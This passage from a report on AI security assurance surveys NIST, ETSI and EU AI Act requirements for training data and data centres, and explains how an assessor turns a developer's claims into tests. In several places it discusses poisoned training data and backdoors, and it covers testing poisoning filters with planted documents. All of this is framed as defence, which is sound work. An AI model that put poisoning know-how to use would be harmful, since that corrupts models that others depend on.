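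The outline lists candidate controls for the finished overlays, including least privilege, provenance, a baseline configuration for machines, penetration testing and an automated response when an integrity check fails. But it is meant for organisations that have already put in place NIST's set of controls for moderate-impact systems, so it may list an enhancement to a control without the control itself. A laboratory that adopted the overlay alone could miss basic protections.

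The moderate set may also be too weak for some machines. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that AI data centres start from NIST's stricter set for high-impact systems and document where processor networks need different controls.

NIST planned to choose the overlay controls by matching them to attacks in the 2025 edition of its attack classification. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of that classification, which focuses on attacks against AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST may have to revisit some of the matches before finalizing the overlays.

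### A draft for AI data centres

Guidance on the machines is at a similar stage. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and cover both training and the cleaning of training data. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, and comments on it closed on 25 September 2026.

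The draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the hardware supply chain and the staff, so it would not replace the security officer's questions to the cloud provider. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft divides responsibility among the operator, its customers and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operator's duties. A customer could wrongly conclude from this that the operator handles everything.

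### The European standard

In April 2025, the standards body ETSI published a technical specification for securing AI, with 13 principles divided into 72 provisions across five phases of a system's life (ETSI, 2025). SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that ETSI later developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards organisations approved by vote. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard addresses risks including data poisoning and weaknesses in complex training practices.

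The standard's numbered provisions are convenient for an assessor, who can record a result for each one. The Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), excludes academics who build and test systems only for research and will not deploy them. A university group that later releases its model to the public would no longer qualify for that exclusion.

Following the European standard EN 304 223 is useful evidence of good security, but a developer should not present it as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a developer gains a legal presumption of compliance by following standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal for that purpose. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition of EN 304 223, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), valid since 31 December 2025, lists no underlying directive or regulation.

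### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, as well as safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 10 requires developers to manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of data used for training, validation and testing. They must also look for biases that could harm people and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

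The example laboratory's general language model is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. If a customer builds a recruitment tool on it, the customer has to show that the tool complies and will need evidence from the laboratory, whose provenance records could become part of the customer's legal documentation.

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these require cybersecurity protection for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The laboratory's run of 5.9 × 10²¹ operations is about 1,700 times smaller than this threshold, while a run of 10²⁶ would be ten times larger.

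As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied Articles 10 and 15 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An assessor should check the current consolidated text of the Act before telling a company that either article already applies to its system.

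### Security, bias, copyright and transparency

Documents about training data often mix security with other duties. NSA discusses unrepresentative data alongside poisoning, and PW.3 puts checks for bias and tampering in the same task. Yet Booth and colleagues say their guidance addresses only cybersecurity risk, and that organisations also have to manage privacy, intellectual property and bias. An assessor should check each duty separately, because a dataset can meet one and fail another.

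| Duty | Question about the licensed articles | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Has anyone changed them without authority? | Matching hashes and signatures |
| Bias | Do they leave out some regions or groups? | A comparison with the people the model will serve |
| Copyright | May the laboratory train on them? | The archive's contract and its agreements with publishers |
| Transparency | What must the laboratory disclose about them? | The published summary and the records behind it |

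If 90% of the training articles came from one country, the model could do badly elsewhere even if every hash matched. Most of Article 10 of the EU AI Act concerns problems of this kind, while Article 15 deals directly with attackers. A company therefore can't answer an assessor's question about poisoning with a bias report.

The duties can also conflict. A public list of sources helps outsiders check a dataset, but it also shows attackers which websites to target next time. Publishing is often still worthwhile, since outsiders found the exam questions in the Soofi S training data only because its developers had published the dataset. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the list after training and leaving out the date of the next collection.

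### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A law or contract can turn NIST guidance into a requirement. Mondaq gives the example of SP 800-53, which contractors must apply under US federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The draft on data centres could become a requirement in the same way once it is final.

Courts and regulators may also use voluntary guidance to judge what a careful company would have done. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark for this. Although this is a lawyers' prediction about a draft, it gives a laboratory good reason to write down why it left out a recommended control.

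Private buyers don't have to wait for either. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and its suppliers agree who will carry out each practice and how each party will attest that it has done so. The laboratory's contract with its cloud provider could assign firmware updates to the provider and package scans to the laboratory. Without such an agreement, each might assume the other was doing both.

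### What a certificate covers

NSA suggests that buyers require a certificate from suppliers, but this certificate covers only known compromised data. NSA also wants the makers of web-scale datasets to certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contains nothing malicious or inaccurate when it is published. It does not require an independent examiner for either certificate, so a supplier can declare its own data clean.

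The word "known" gives suppliers a reason not to look for poisoned data. A supplier that never looks can truthfully say that it knows of none, while one that looks and finds some has to disclose it or delay the sale. The laboratory can improve the certificate by requiring the archive to identify the files by hash and describe the checks it ran, with their dates and results. That would make it easier to prove a statement false and would let the laboratory repeat some of the checks.

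Certificates from outside auditors are stronger evidence, but they often cover less than buyers assume. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an organisation's system for managing information security within a stated scope, which may exclude the building that holds the laboratory's servers. Many cloud providers offer a SOC 2 report, which comes in two types. Type 1 assesses the design of controls on a particular date, and Type 2 also tests whether they worked over a period. The security officer should ask for a Type 2 report, check that it covers the right service and building, and read the exceptions the auditor found. Neither an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report shows whether the training data contains a backdoor.

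### Turning a claim into tests

Suppose a hospital wants to use the laboratory's model, and the sales material claims that the laboratory trained it "only on approved data, using secure machines". An assessor cannot test this as written, because "approved" and "secure" could mean almost anything. The assessor turns it into three narrower claims:

- Every document in the training snapshot came from a source that the officer had approved.
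- Nobody could approve their own change to the data.
- All eight servers ran the signed software image throughout the run.

NIST's manual for assessing SP 800-53 controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods: examining documents and records, interviewing people, and testing. Interviews help the assessor learn how people really do the work, but the answers need supporting evidence. The table lists evidence the assessor could collect for each claim.

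| Control | Written policy | Sampled record | Attempted violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A rule that every document needs a recorded source | 60 documents traced from the snapshot back to their suppliers | Changing one character in a copy of a data file and asking the training program to load it |
| Access | A rule that two people must approve each version | Approval logs, checked for two different signers and compared with the payroll | Using a data engineer's account to try to approve that engineer's own change |
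| Machine configuration | A list of approved images and settings | Signed start-up reports from all eight servers | Starting a server with an altered package and asking for the storage key |

A policy is the weakest evidence because the laboratory could have written it the day before the assessment. It is still worth reading because it sets out what should happen and who is responsible, and without it there may be no agreed rule to test. The assessor should check that the policy existed before the training run and that the people named in it know about it.

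### Choosing records to sample

The assessor, not the laboratory, should choose the records. Starting with documents in the snapshot and looking for their provenance records can reveal documents that have none. If the assessor instead starts with 60 provenance records and looks for the matching documents, every document in the sample will have a record.

If all 60 documents have a valid source, the share without one is probably below 5%, but that could still mean up to 7 million documents in the corpus. If three of the 60 have no source, the best estimate is 5%, but the share could plausibly be as high as 12%, or about 17 million documents. A sample this small is therefore useful mainly for finding a process that often fails.

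Software can check every hash and signature in the corpus, so the assessor should use the sample to check what software cannot, such as whether the archive really supplied an article. The assessor should ask the archive directly, because a copy of the delivery list from the laboratory would not be independent evidence. The laboratory may also have tuned its screening filters on its own test documents, so the assessor should test the filters by adding different documents to a separate copy of the data.

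The assessor may not need to sample when checking access and machines. The laboratory has eight training servers and perhaps a few dozen approved dataset versions, few enough to check them all.

### Trying to break a control

Trying to violate a control gives the most direct evidence of whether it works. The assessor needs the laboratory's consent, and also the cloud provider's if the test touches the provider's systems. The assessor should use a test job and a copy of the data, so that no altered text reaches the real model if the control fails.

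A server with an altered image may fail to obtain the storage key only because its network connection is down. The assessor should therefore repeat the request with the approved image and confirm that the server receives the key. If both requests fail, the assessor cannot tell from the test whether the control works.

A successful refusal also shows only that the control worked at that time, against that attempt. During the actual run, the officer might have made an exception for a replacement server, which the test would miss but the logs could reveal. Attempted violations therefore work best alongside records that show whether the control was switched on during the run.

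The laboratory returns its rented servers after training, so an assessor who arrives a month later cannot test one by starting it with an altered image. The best remaining evidence would be the signed start-up reports and the results of the laboratory's own tests. A customer who expects to need an independent assessment should arrange it before training begins. The assessor should report anything they could not test as "not tested" rather than "passed".

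### Fixed rules and flexible guidance

Critics of the current guidance fairly point out that developers can ignore voluntary recommendations and suppliers can write their own certificates. Even developers who follow PW.3 can largely choose how to look for poisoned data. NSA acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data, because the models and the research are changing quickly. Two laboratories could therefore claim to follow the same guidance while one catches far more poisoned data than the other.

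The argument for flexible standards is that systems and attacks differ. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which received more than 1,400 comments, gave each security outcome one of three priority levels. NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) that it preferred to remove the levels. A hospital and a shop have different priorities, and an organisation may already follow another profile whose priorities conflict with those in the draft. NIST also worried that the priorities would quickly become outdated, and that a low rating could make it harder for a security team to get funding for a control its organisation badly needs.

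The NSA advised outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, but later experiments undermined that advice. This shows the danger of mandating a method too early. If the law had required the NSA's method, laboratories would have had to keep spending money on it until the law changed.

The case for flexible requirements is weaker for controls that do not depend on recognising the latest attack. An assessor can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a hash matches or a former writer's account is closed. NSA's rule about aborting a run after a failed certificate check is already this exact. Some commenters on the Cyber AI Profile asked for agreed minimum standards of this kind, including for provenance checkpoints and lists of machine settings.

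Filtering needs a different kind of rule. A customer could let the laboratory choose its filters but require it to report how many of an assessor's test documents the filters caught and how much clean text they removed. This would make laboratories easier to compare without forcing them all to use the same method. The test documents would have to change regularly so that developers couldn't tune their filters to pass. The hospital could put the hash and access checks in the main contract and the filter tests in an annex that both sides revise each year.
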